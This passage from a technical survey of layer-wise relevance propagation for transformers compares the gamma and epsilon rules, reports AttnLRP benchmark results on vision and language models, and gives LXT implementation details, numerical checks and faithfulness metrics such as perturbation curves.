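An extreme case is a network that applies the same function ten times in a row. The function, which two ReLUs can compute, rises linearly from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls linearly back to 0 as the input goes from 0.5 to 1. The network's output still lies between 0 and 1, but its graph consists of 1,024 straight pieces whose slopes alternate between 1,024 and −1,024. Near an input of 0.5, Gradient×Input therefore jumps between about 512 and −512 when the input changes by a thousandth. The epsilon rule has the same problem because it agrees with Gradient×Input in a ReLU network.

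Achtibat and colleagues report that LRP heatmaps for large language models are sparse and have no visible noise. They suggest that these models may be more robust because text is discrete, but they did not test this. Summation may also reduce the noise. A token's score in LLaMA 2-7b is a sum over 4,096 embedding entries, so much of the noise can cancel, while a pixel's score is a sum over only three colour channels.

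### How the gamma rule limits cancellation

The gamma rule gives extra weight to the contributions that have the same sign as the unit's total. Write $z^+$ for $\max(0, z)$, with $z_{ij}$ and $z_j$ as in the epsilon rule. If the total $z_j$ is positive, input $i$ receives

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{z_j + \gamma\sum_k z_{kj}^+}\,R_j .$$

If $z_j$ is negative, the rule boosts the negative contributions in the same way. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives the epsilon rule without its stabiliser, and letting $\gamma$ go to infinity gives the $z^+$ rule, which leaves out negative contributions to a positive total.

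The sums from the first section, 5 − 4 and 5 − 4.9, show the effect. Each total has a relevance of 1:

| $\gamma$ | Shares for 5 − 4 | Shares for 5 − 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 and −4 | 50 and −49 |
| 0.05 | 4.2 and −3.2 | 15 and −14 |
| 0.25 | 2.78 and −1.78 | 4.63 and −3.63 |
| infinite | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

The shares add up to 1 in every case, so the rule conserves relevance except for what the biases absorb. It also limits the size of the shares. When the total is positive and there is no bias, the denominator is at least $\gamma$ times the sum of the positive contributions, so the positive contributions together receive at most $(1+\gamma)/\gamma$ times the unit's relevance. This limit is 5 times the unit's relevance for $\gamma = 0.25$ and 21 times for $\gamma = 0.05$. The epsilon rule has no such limit when $\varepsilon$ is negligible.

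This matters for shattering because a unit can have a large gradient even when its own value is almost zero. Suppose the total of 0.1 also has a relevance of 0.1. The epsilon rule passes back 5 and −4.9, just as Gradient×Input would. The gamma rule with $\gamma = 0.25$ passes back only 0.46 and −0.36, so units whose inputs nearly cancel have little influence on the heatmap.

The drawback is a bias towards terms with the same sign as the total. In the first sum, the −4 reduced the total from 5 to 1, but its share shrinks towards zero as $\gamma$ grows.

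### Which layers use it

For ViTs, Achtibat and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.25$ in the convolution that turns pixels into patch vectors and $\gamma = 0.05$ in the linear layers outside attention. They keep the epsilon rule for the layers that compute the queries, keys and values and for the layer that combines the heads.

Achtibat and colleagues chose these settings by a grid search, which they describe as computationally very demanding. They tried several rules for each type of layer, including epsilon, gamma and $z^+$, and kept the combination that scored best in a perturbation test. They warn that other models may need different values, although CP-LRP and AttnLRP ended up with the same settings.

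A similar rule for the softmax keeps only the positive terms of its linear approximation. This rule takes more computation, so Achtibat and colleagues recommend bypassing the softmax, as CP-LRP does, when speed matters. They justify this by noting that the two methods differ little on standard ViTs.

### The ImageNet test of 2024

Achtibat and colleagues explained predictions for 3,200 ImageNet images, then set pixels to zero in order of relevance, starting from either the least or the most relevant, and tracked the logit. The score is the area between the two resulting curves, as in the LLaMA 2-7b ablation. For AttnLRP on ViT-B-16, the logit averaged 7.67 with the least relevant pixels removed first and 1.48 with the most relevant first, which gives a score of 6.19. The corresponding averages for SmoothGrad were 3.58 and 3.63, so its ranking was no better than chance.

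These are the main results, including two larger models. ViT-L-32 has patches 32 pixels wide:

| Method | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 0.96 | 1.45 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
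| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP, gamma rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

On ViT-B-16, switching CP-LRP from the epsilon rule to the gamma rule raised the score by 3.53. Switching from CP-LRP to AttnLRP, which propagates relevance through the softmax, then raised it by only 0.13, so the gamma rule accounts for about 96 per cent of the total gain. The pattern is the same on the larger models, where the gamma rule added 2.01 and 1.92 and AttnLRP added a further 0.20 and 0.07. Each score has a standard error of 0.04, so the 0.07 gain may be due to chance. The test did not include AttnLRP with the epsilon rule, so it does not show how much the softmax rule would add without the gamma rule.

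These results are also hard to explain by depth. ViT-L has 24 blocks and ViT-B has 12, so shattering should do more damage in ViT-L. But CP-LRP with the epsilon rule reached 71 and 68 per cent of its gamma-rule score on the two large models, compared with 42 per cent on ViT-B-16. The gamma rule clearly helps, but the test doesn't show that shattering is the reason.

The tuning gave LRP some advantage, because Achtibat and colleagues chose $\gamma$ using the same kind of test as the final comparison. They also tuned SmoothGrad, AtMan and the rollout methods, but ran Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP with default settings. For KernelSHAP, they divided each picture into about 100 regions and estimated Shapley values from 2,000 masked copies. All pixels in a region get the same score, so KernelSHAP cannot rank them against each other.

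### Localisation and stability

Two 2026 studies with the same lead author tested AttnLRP on ViTs independently of its developers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) used the Pointing Game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the object. On ViT-B-16 and 1,000 pictures, AttnLRP scored 0.83, compared with 0.64 for Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and attention rollout. But SmoothGrad (0.85) scored higher, as did LIME (0.87), which fits a simple linear model to masked copies of the picture, and Grad-CAM (0.93), which weights a late layer's feature maps by their gradients.

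SmoothGrad's good result seems to contradict its failure in the 2024 test. One likely reason is that Nishankar and colleagues take the absolute value of all scores before the test. This suits a raw gradient, whose sign does not show whether a pixel raised or lowered the output. With LRP, however, the highest-scoring pixel may then be one with strongly negative relevance. The Pointing Game is also an easy test of plausibility, since a random point scored 0.61.

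Their stability test is more directly about noise. It measures how much a heatmap changes when the picture changes slightly, so lower scores are better. AttnLRP scored 0.93 and Gradient×Input 3.29, which fits the idea that LRP reduces the noise in the gradient. SmoothGrad scored 0.70, and attention rollout had the best score at 0.09. But rollout's heatmap does not depend on the class it is supposed to explain, so a stable heatmap can still be a poor explanation.

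### Hierarchical vision transformers

Many newer vision models do not keep a fixed grid of patches. Swin computes attention inside small windows and merges neighbouring patches between stages, while EfficientViT replaces softmax attention with linear attention. The first benchmark left AttnLRP's results for such models blank because its software has no specific rules for their attention. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) ran AttnLRP on them anyway and compared it with HiLRP, their extension of CP-LRP. HiLRP treats patch merging as a linear layer and window shifts as a reordering that leaves relevance unchanged.

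| Model | AttnLRP: pointing score | AttnLRP: relevance sum / logit | HiLRP: pointing score | HiLRP: relevance sum / logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

The zeros come from normalisation layers that the software did not recognise. Without the identity rule, positive and negative relevance cancel in these layers, as in the vector (3, 4). A heatmap whose scores sum to zero can still peak on the object, so a good pointing score does not rule out this error. HiLRP keeps the total from falling to zero, but on EfficientViT-B1 the pixel scores still sum to 87 per cent less than the logit, so the description "conservation-valid" overstates the result.

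HiLRP uses CP-LRP's attention rule because that rule kept 0.82 of the relevance in an ablation, while the AttnLRP softmax rule kept 0.29. However, the softmax rule localised better on ViT-B. In the main comparison, AttnLRP scored 0.78 and HiLRP 0.70 on that model, but AttnLRP scored 0.84 and HiLRP 0.90 on DeiT-B. With 100 images, a score near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04, so these differences are weak evidence for either rule.

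The choice of $\gamma$ remains a problem. HiLRP uses 0.25 in linear layers, five times the value Achtibat and colleagues chose, and lowers it to 0.05 in EfficientViT's convolutions. On EfficientViT-B2, relevance grew sharply without the gamma rule and recovered only at the largest $\gamma$ tested. Nishankar and colleagues found that localisation depended on $\gamma$ in every model.

Their printed formula boosts positive weights, whereas the one above boosts positive contributions. The two agree only if all inputs are positive. Suppose the sum 5 − 4 comes from an input of 1 with a weight of 5 and an input of −1 with a weight of 4. With $\gamma = 0.25$, their formula changes the terms to 6.25 and −5, so the shares are still 5 and −4 and the cancellation is as strong as before.

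HiLRP also matched sampled Shapley values more closely than Integrated Gradients did, in a test on segments of 50 pictures. Its rank correlations were 0.53 on Swin-T, 0.53 on PVT-v2 and 0.42 on EfficientViT-B2, while those of Integrated Gradients were between 0.19 and 0.28. This is better evidence than the pointing scores, because Shapley values measure changes in the model's output. The comparison did not include AttnLRP.

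### Removing whole patches

LRP has a smaller lead over rollout in a perturbation test on patches. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removes the 196 patches one at a time and again measures the area between the two curves. On ImageNet, a baseline that the results table labels only "LRP" scored 0.340, and attention rollout scored 0.269. AGCAM, which combines attention with gradients, scored 0.369, and the paper's own method, BiCAM, scored 0.382. The order was the same on a two-class set of VOC photographs, where LRP scored 0.403, rollout 0.148, AGCAM 0.427 and BiCAM 0.463.

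The label could refer to any of several LRP variants, so the result does not contradict the 2024 finding for AttnLRP. Scoring whole patches also removes LRP's advantage in resolution, and adding up the relevance within each patch may cancel some of the pixel noise.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models process image patches and text together and answer in words. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares AttnLRP with six other existing methods and the method it introduces, VTRACE, on Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers explained the model's complete responses to questions from six visual reasoning benchmarks, including the intermediate reasoning. They then removed or restored input tokens in order of the scores each method assigned and measured how likely the model was to produce the same response.

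When only image tokens were ranked, AttnLRP had the best average deletion score of the existing methods (lower is better), with 0.376 against 0.382 for FlashTrace and 0.414 for attention rollout. The three were practically tied on insertion, at about 0.58 (higher is better). VTRACE beat all the existing methods, averaging 0.338 on deletion and 0.636 on insertion. AttnLRP is therefore competitive here, but it doesn't have the large lead over rollout that it had on ViT-B-16.

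VTRACE did less well when image and text tokens were ranked together. FlashTrace, which traces influence through the words of the reasoning, beat it on both measures in five of the six benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues argue that existing methods rank image evidence too low and miss influence that reaches the answer through many weak paths. Their ablation supports the second point more strongly. Removing the tracing of indirect paths lowered VTRACE's joint insertion score from 0.610 to 0.470, while removing the step that balances image against text lowered it only to 0.602.

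Noise can also build up in vision-language models with methods other than LRP. *GLIMPSE* (2025) tested a propagation method that combines attention with gradients and found that it matched human attention poorly when run through all layers. Restricting it to the last 12 layers improved the match substantially. The closer match is evidence about plausibility, but stopping early leaves out whatever the earlier layers contributed to the answer.

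## Computing the scores and checking the computation

To compute LRP scores for a transformer, one chooses a number to explain and a set of rules, then runs the model forward once and backward once. Faulty code can produce a convincing heatmap, so the procedure ends with numerical checks.

### Choose the quantity to explain

An output logit is the simplest target, but much of it may have nothing to do with the question of interest. After "The key to the cabinets", a language model has to prefer "is" to "are". The same text also raises both verbs above words that cannot follow it, and an explanation of the "is" logit includes that shared part. Here are invented scores for the two logits:

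| Token | "is" | "are" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| key | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| to | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| the | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| cabinets | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Sum | 12 | 10 | 2 |

"Cabinets" supports both verbs, but it supports the plural more strongly. Only the difference shows this, because the "is" column alone shows just the support for the singular. Arras and colleagues explain this difference for about 28,600 Wikipedia sentences in which at least one noun between the subject and the verb differs from the subject in number, as "cabinets" does here.

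Computing the difference still takes only one backward pass. Once the forward pass has fixed the activations, the scores depend linearly on the starting values, so the backward pass can start with 1 at "is" and −1 at "are". The result depends on the alternative chosen. Comparing "is" with "was" would highlight evidence about tense, and the evidence about number would mostly cancel.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies this kind of target to language model errors, explaining the logit of a wrong token minus that of the correct one. Results were mixed across benchmarks and model sizes.

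Using the difference between two logits also removes the effect of adding a constant to every logit, which changes the scores but not the probabilities. Suppose the most likely word has a logit of −80 and the next most likely has −85. The scores for the most likely word sum to about −80, so the text seems to count against the word the model chose.

This happens with GPT-2. According to the *Quickstart* guide for LXT, the software library that Achtibat and colleagues released with AttnLRP, most of GPT-2's logits are negative and its heatmaps can have reversed signs, especially for short prompts. LXT's developers suggest starting with 1 at the chosen word and $-1/N$ at every other word in a vocabulary of $N$, so that the target is roughly the chosen logit minus the average logit. They have not benchmarked this remedy. They call it equivalent to explaining the softmax output, but that is true,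 up to a common factor, only if all words are equally likely.

### Probabilities and the saturated softmax

To explain a probability, relevance has to pass through the final softmax. Write $R(z_k)$ for a token's score when the target is the logit $z_k$, and $p_k$ for the probability of word $k$. Applying the AttnLRP softmax rule to the probability of word $c$ gives the token

$$R(p_c) = p_c(1-p_c)\Big[R(z_c) - \sum_{k\neq c}\frac{p_k}{1-p_c}\,R(z_k)\Big].$$

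The bracket compares the chosen word with a probability-weighted average of its rivals. If "is" and "are" were the only words, the bracket would equal the last column of the table. The factor in front is 0.105 for a lead of 2 and about 0.00005 for a lead of 10, so the scores shrink as the model becomes more confident.

In exact arithmetic, shrinking every score by the same factor would not change the heatmap's pattern. But language models often use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which any probability between about 0.998 and 1 rounds to 1. When the chosen logit's probability rounds to 1, the softmax rule assigns that logit exactly zero while the other logits keep small shares, so the heatmap explains only the other logits.

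The higher softmax temperature discussed earlier avoids this saturation. LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* sets the temperature to 2 and states that this increases contrast in the heatmap, but it gives no tests to support the claim. Changing the temperature also changes how much weight each rival gets. Starting from a chosen difference between logits avoids the saturation without requiring a temperature setting.

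For an answer of several tokens, one can add up the heatmaps of the individual tokens. Achtibat and colleagues did this for Mixtral by starting a single backward pass at all the answer positions.

### Choose the rules and run the two passes

The AttnLRP rules, with the epsilon rule in linear layers, work for most language models. For GPT-2, LXT also includes CP-LRP, which performed better on that model in tests by Arras and colleagues. ViTs also need the gamma rule, which LXT implements through Zennit, a more general LRP library. LXT's ViT example produces heatmaps for 15 combinations of $\gamma$ values, and the user judges them by eye. This favours the heatmap that looks most plausible, which may not be the most faithful.

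With the rules in place, the computation for a language model has five steps:

1. Convert the token numbers to embeddings and turn on gradient tracking for them. The token numbers themselves are integers and have no derivative.
2. Turn off gradients for the model's weights, which saves memory.
3. Run the model on the embeddings and select the target from its logits.
4. Run the modified backward pass from the target.
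5. Multiply each embedding by its gradient, entry by entry, and sum over the entries to get one score per token.

Multiplying activations by gradients at any other layer gives the relevance there, without another pass. LXT divides the token scores by the largest absolute score before drawing them. This changes their sum, so any check of conservation has to come before the division.

### Write the rules explicitly or modify the gradient

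LXT's original mode replaces every operation whose ordinary gradient is not already a relevance rule. The replacement for a linear layer stores the inputs, weights and outputs during the forward pass. During the backward pass, it divides the incoming relevance by the output plus $\varepsilon$, then multiplies by the weights and the inputs. Residual connections also need replacing. If the two branches carry 5 and −4, and their sum of 1 has relevance 1, an ordinary backward pass would send 1 down each branch, whereas the epsilon rule sends 5 and −4. In this mode the backward pass starts with the value of the logit and gives the relevance at the embeddings directly, so step 5 is only a sum.

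The other approach keeps the ordinary backward pass and multiplies by the input at the end. Linear layers and residual additions then need no change, because Gradient×Input and the epsilon rule give the same result for them. Arras and colleagues, who trace this approach to Eberle and colleagues (2023), supplied a full set of proofs and extended it to AttnLRP.

The extension needs a product that passes half its relevance to each factor. Arras and colleagues split the product $ab$ into two halves and detach one, which means that the software treats it as a constant in the backward pass:

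$$\hat z = \tfrac12\,ab + \big[\tfrac12\,ab\big]_{\text{detach}} .$$

The value is still $ab$, but only half of it passes on a gradient. If Gradient×Input gives the product the relevance $R_z = \hat z\,\partial f/\partial\hat z$, then

$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{\partial f}{\partial a} &= \tfrac12\,b\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \hat z},\\
R_a = a\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a} &= \tfrac12\,ab\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \hat z}\\
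&= \tfrac12\,\hat z\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \hat z} = \tfrac12 R_z ,
\end{aligned}$$

and the same holds for $b$. This is the uniform rule. For $2\times3$ with relevance 6, the gradient with respect to the 2 falls from 3 to 1.5, and multiplying by 2 gives a relevance of 3.

The other rules need similar changes:

| Part of the model | Change for AttnLRP |
|---|---|
| Linear layers, residual additions, softmax | None |
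| Activation $g(z)$, such as GELU | Write it as $z\,[g(z)/z]_{\text{detach}}$ |
| Product of gate and signal in the MLP | Halve the gradient |
| $QK^\top$ and $AV$ | Halve the gradient after each product |
| LayerNorm and RMSNorm | Detach the denominator |

For CP-LRP, one detaches the attention weights instead of halving at $AV$, and the gradient never reaches $QK^\top$.

The modified gradient also does not divide by the output of a linear layer, so it needs no $\varepsilon$. The two modes therefore differ slightly where contributions nearly cancel and $\varepsilon$ absorbs part of the relevance.

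Arras and colleagues compared the speed of LRPx, their own implementation of the modified gradient, with that of LXT's explicit mode on the first 1,000 sentences of the agreement dataset. On two types of GPU, LRPx's median speed-up for AttnLRP was 1.83 to 1.98 times on BERT-base and 1.54 to 1.61 times on Llama-3.2-1B. The dataset's sentences are short, with a median of 28 tokens for BERT and 9 for Llama, so these speed-ups may not hold for long prompts.

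### The current state of LXT

LXT has since adopted the modified gradient as its "efficient" mode, and its developers say they will maintain only this mode from now on. The page for release 2.1, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, lists LLaMA 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT, GPT-2 and ViTs as supported. It lists Qwen 3 as experimental because the scores lean towards the first token. Mixtral and T5 are on neither list for the efficient mode, but the explicit mode has modified versions of both. Debug XAI, a Microsoft toolkit for analysing model failures, builds on LXT.

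LXT works by replacing functions inside Hugging Face's Transformers library, so an update to that library can break it. The developers tested LXT 2.1 with Transformers 4.52.4 and PyTorch 2.6.0.

Commercial use of LXT may be limited. Its BSD-3 licence normally permits such use, but the accompanying note describes LRP as a patented technology that is free only for personal and scientific purposes.

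### Rules for operations instead of modules

LXT needs new code for each model family because it changes named modules, such as the Llama MLP. In December 2025, Lee and Millan Arias proposed DynamicLRP, which instead attaches rules to elementary operations, such as additions and matrix products. PyTorch records every operation of the forward pass in a computation graph, which it uses to compute gradients. DynamicLRP goes backward through this graph and applies a rule at each node, leaving the model's code unchanged.

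The graph stores only what the gradient calculation needs. The gradient of $a + b$ is 1 for both terms, so PyTorch does not keep $a$ and $b$ at that node, but LRP uses their values to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP solves this with a "Promise", which holds the relevance at the addition while the method searches further back along both branches for stored values from which it can recompute $a$ and $b$. It then divides the relevance and propagates the shares through the operations it passed during the search.

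Residual connections can block this search, because one branch may wait for relevance from a node that is itself waiting for the other branch. DynamicLRP then lets the search run ahead of the normal order.

DynamicLRP's rules for 47 operations covered 31,440 (99.92 per cent) of the 31,465 graph nodes in 15 models for text, images and audio. A split operation in the Mamba model accounted for 24 of the 25 uncovered nodes. A node counts as covered if a rule exists for it, even if the rule is a poor one. For example, an addition counts as covered even when its rule distributes relevance in proportion to the inputs' absolute values and loses their signs.

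Lee and Millan Arias measured the cost on ViT-B-16. GradientSHAP, one of the comparison methods, averages gradients at random points between the input and a set of baselines:

| Method | Iterations per second | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 59.89 | 2.1 GB |
| DynamicLRP | 9.74 | 1.6 GB |
| AttnLRP | 6.02 | 0.96 GB |
| GradientSHAP | 3.32 | 8.6 GB |
| Integrated Gradients | not measurable | over 12 GB |

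DynamicLRP was faster than AttnLRP here but used more memory because it needs the full computation graph. On the convolutional network VGG16, it was slower than Zennit (21.79 vs. 29.41 iterations per second) and used more memory (2.3 vs. 1.4 GB).

Both LRP methods were far slower than Gradient×Input, although computing the modified gradient should take about as long. The gamma rule is a likely reason, because it adds matrix products in every linear layer. LRP for language models does not normally use this rule, so the gap should be smaller there.

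### Time and memory against perturbation

A perturbation method that changes one token at a time needs a forward pass for each token. For the 512-token Wikipedia passages that Achtibat and colleagues used in their tests, that means 512 forward passes, while LRP needs one forward and one backward pass. But the same 512 passes give the change in every logit, whereas LRP needs a new backward pass for each target.

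Perturbation also needs less memory, because it can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them, while LRP has to keep them for the backward pass. Gradient checkpointing reduces LRP's memory use by storing only some activations and recomputing the rest during the backward pass, which adds a second forward pass. In a model with 36 blocks, for example, one can store the input to every sixth block and recompute six blocks at a time, so that memory holds 6 stored inputs and the activations of 6 blocks instead of the activations of all 36.

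With this scheme, memory grows with the square root of the number of layers. Achtibat and colleagues give this figure in their table and in LXT's documentation, but they describe the growth as logarithmic in the text of their paper. With checkpointing on and weights compressed to 4 bits, LXT's explicit mode runs Mixtral 8x7b in about 30 GB of GPU memory.

### Check that the forward pass is unchanged

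The modified model must produce the same logits as the original, apart from rounding. Comparing the logits would catch an error in LXT's instructions for adding new models. The sample code for RMSNorm subtracts the mean, which RMSNorm does not do. For the vector (3, 4), the code gives (−0.71, 0.71) instead of (0.85, 1.13).

Checkpointing can cause a similar fault. The Transformers library allows it only in training mode, which also turns on dropout, the random removal of activations. LXT sets the dropout rate to zero, but someone who modifies a model by hand has to do this themselves. If the same prompt gives different logits on two runs, dropout is a likely cause.

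### Check the sum

Arras and colleagues suggest a sanity check for conservation: set all the model's biases to zero and compare the sum of the token scores with the logit. The altered model may make poor predictions, but that does not matter because the test concerns the code. The attention weights must also be constant, as in CP-LRP, so that no softmax absorbs relevance. Different errors leave different sums:

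| Sum of the token scores | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| About zero | The gradient still passes through the denominator of the final normalisation |
| The square of the logit | The modified backward pass starts with the logit's value instead of 1 |
| Far from the logit, often too large | A product passes its full relevance to both factors |
| Slightly wrong | An activation still uses its ordinary slope, or the position vectors' share is missing |

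LXT's examples for GPT-2 and BERT take the scores at a point before the model adds its position vectors (and, in BERT, the vectors that mark text segments). As with DeiT, the sum is complete only if the scores are taken after these additions.

One can test the AttnLRP attention rules by recording how much relevance each softmax absorbs and adding it to the token scores. In the two-token head used earlier, this total equals the output.

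Individual scores can be wrong even when their sum is correct. A stricter test is to run the explicit and efficient modes on a small model in high precision and compare their scores token by token.

### Check the attention code

Many models compute attention with a fused kernel (commonly FlashAttention), a single GPU routine that computes the output directly from queries, keys and values. If the model uses such a kernel, changes to the separate matrix products have no effect. The backward pass then returns ordinary gradients for attention, but the forward check doesn't detect the fault because the logits are still correct.

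LXT handles fused attention kernels by halving the gradients of the queries and keys before the kernel and the gradient of the output after it. This halves the value gradients once and the query and key gradients twice, as AttnLRP requires. Running the same prompt with fused and unfused attention should give the same token scores, up to rounding.

### Check precision and small denominators

Low precision does the most damage when large positive and negative scores cancel. Around 1,000, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 4 apart. Scores of 1,001 and −1,000 therefore become 1,000 and −1,000, and their sum changes from 1 to 0. LXT multiplies the embedding by its gradient in bfloat16, then converts the products to 32-bit numbers before summing them. Converting the embedding and gradient first would avoid rounding the products to bfloat16.

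Arras and colleagues found that numerical precision had almost no effect on their accuracy measures. This suggests that the most relevant tokens usually keep their rank, but those measures do not test whether the scores still sum to the logit. Achtibat and colleagues ran all their experiments in bfloat16 and did not determine how quantised formats affect the scores.

Small denominators are a further risk in the explicit mode. The sample code for linear layers adds $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ whatever the sign of the output, so an output of $-10^{-6}$ gives a denominator of zero. Giving $\varepsilon$ the sign of the output, as the epsilon rule requires, prevents this. If a heatmap contains extreme scores, printing the largest absolute relevance in each layer shows where they begin. Repeating the calculation in higher precision and with a different $\varepsilon$ helps to distinguish rounding errors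 from an unstable rule. Large scores that persist may come from real cancellation between contributions.

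## What faithfulness means and how it is measured

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. For example, a heatmap that highlights "ice" and "bear" as the reasons for the output "Arctic" looks right to anyone who knows where polar bears live, and would look right even if the model had relied on something else.

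A text generator trained on explanations written by people can produce convincing reasons for a prediction, but those reasons need not reflect how the model made it. Jacovi and Goldberg consider convincing but unfaithful explanations potentially the most dangerous kind. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation is the model's reasoning.

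Measuring whether explanations help users does not show whether they are faithful either. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system, although its heatmaps would have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against testing faithfulness with human annotations. An explanation has to account for wrong predictions too, and for those the annotation shows what the model should have used, not what it did use. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats plausibility as an aim of whoever gives the explanation, not as a property of the explanation.

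Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any method to be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They propose measuring the degree of faithfulness for particular models, tasks or kinds of input.

### Why conservation is not enough

Conservation does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful or plausible. Giving every token an equal share of the relevance also conserves the total, as Montavon and colleagues pointed out for pixels. Anyone could assign these shares without looking inside the model, and they are not plausible either, because they don't highlight any token over the others.

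Conservation is not necessary for a good ranking either. Multiplying every score by ten breaks conservation but keeps the tokens in the same order, and several of the tests below use only the order. Conservation provides a scale, so a reader can compare a token's score with the logit. Achtibat and colleagues add a second requirement for faithfulness, that the decomposition approximate the original function as closely as possible. How well the token scores do this can only be determined by testing the model.

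### Perturbation curves

The most common test removes tokens in order of relevance and records the output after each removal. If the scores are faithful, the output should fall quickly when the most relevant tokens go first (MoRF) and slowly when the least relevant go first (LeRF). Here is an invented case with four tokens:

| Tokens removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
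| Most relevant first | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.14 |
| Least relevant first | 4 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3 | 0 | 2.88 |
| Gap | 0 | 2.9 | 3 | 2.8 | 0 | 1.74 |

The mean gap of 1.74 is the faithfulness score. Reversing the ranking would give −1.74, and random rankings give zero on average.

Researchers usually average the curves over a dataset, which can hide their shape. In an image test from *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), removing pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients lowered the output fastest at first, but the decline then stalled. A method can therefore be good at finding the first few important inputs and poor at ranking the rest.

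The test also ignores the size of the scores, so scores of 10, 3, 2 and 1 give the same curves as scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. A related test, sensitivity-n, removes a fixed number of inputs and compares the sum of their scores with the drop in the output.

### Why use both orders

Each curve depends on both the quality of the ranking and how much removing tokens lowers the output in general. Suppose a different replacement token lowers the output by another 0.2 at each of the three middle points, whichever tokens are removed. The MoRF mean falls from 1.14 to 1.02, which looks better, and the LeRF mean falls from 2.88 to 2.76, which looks worse, but the gap between them stays at 1.74.

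Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, give a more general argument. They measure probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, and compare each curve with the mean output $b$ under random removal:

$$\underbrace{(b - \text{MoRF})}_{\text{at most } b} + \underbrace{(\text{LeRF} - b)}_{\text{at most } 1-b} = \text{LeRF} - \text{MoRF}.$$

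If the model fails after almost any removal, $b$ might be 0.1. Even a perfect ranking could then beat a random one by only 0.1 in the MoRF test, so that test hardly separates good methods from bad ones. The LeRF test has the same problem if the model tolerates most removals. The gap can reach 1 in either case.

To check this, Blücher and colleagues ranked several attribution methods on 100 ImageNet pictures under 40 set-ups, which differed in the model, the size of the removed regions and what replaced them. The MoRF test produced 17 different rankings and the LeRF test 23. The gap between the two tests produced just 7, which differed only in the order of neighbouring and low-ranked methods. LRP's score also varied much less across set-ups when measured by the gap (variance 0.0005) than by MoRF (0.011) or LeRF (0.013).

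That is good evidence that the gap is more consistent, but a consistent measure can still be wrong. The rankings came from two versions of one convolutional network, so we can only assume that they are stable in language models. Achtibat and colleagues adopted the gap for LLaMA 2-7b but measured logits, which have no upper limit. Doubling all of a model's logits would double its score, so scores from different models are not comparable.

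### What replaces a removed token

A model needs some input at every position, so anything removed must be replaced, and the choice of replacement can reverse a result. Blücher and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with LRP and plain gradients. When they replaced patches with ones from random training images, Integrated Gradients was best in the MoRF test and worst in the LeRF test. Both results reversed when an image generator filled in the patches instead.

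*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that removing pixels from an image can lower a model's output because the pixels carried information or because the altered image no longer resembles anything from training. How unfamiliar an altered image is depends more on the model than on how the image looks. One of the three models that Blücher and colleagues studied had learned to ignore blank patches by training on heavily altered images. It still recognised objects when much of the image was covered, whereas the standard version of the same network did not.

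In their tests on LLaMA 2-7b, Achtibat and colleagues replaced a token's embedding with a vector of zeros. This vector corresponds to no word, but the position stays in the sequence. The linear layers of LLaMA 2 have no biases, so a zero vector gives a query of zero in the first block. The position then attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens and takes in the average of their values. Later tokens still give it some attention, because an attention score of zero produces a nonzero weight.

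The unknown-word marker that Ali and colleagues used is at least in the model's vocabulary. Deleting a token shifts the position of every later token. The choice of replacement also affects attribution methods that themselves mask words. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used LIME to find two planted words in short film reviews classified by BERT. LIME recovered 88 per cent of the planted words with the unknown-word marker but only 62 per cent with BERT's own mask token. The researchers suspect that the mask token did worse because it does not occur during fine-tuning.

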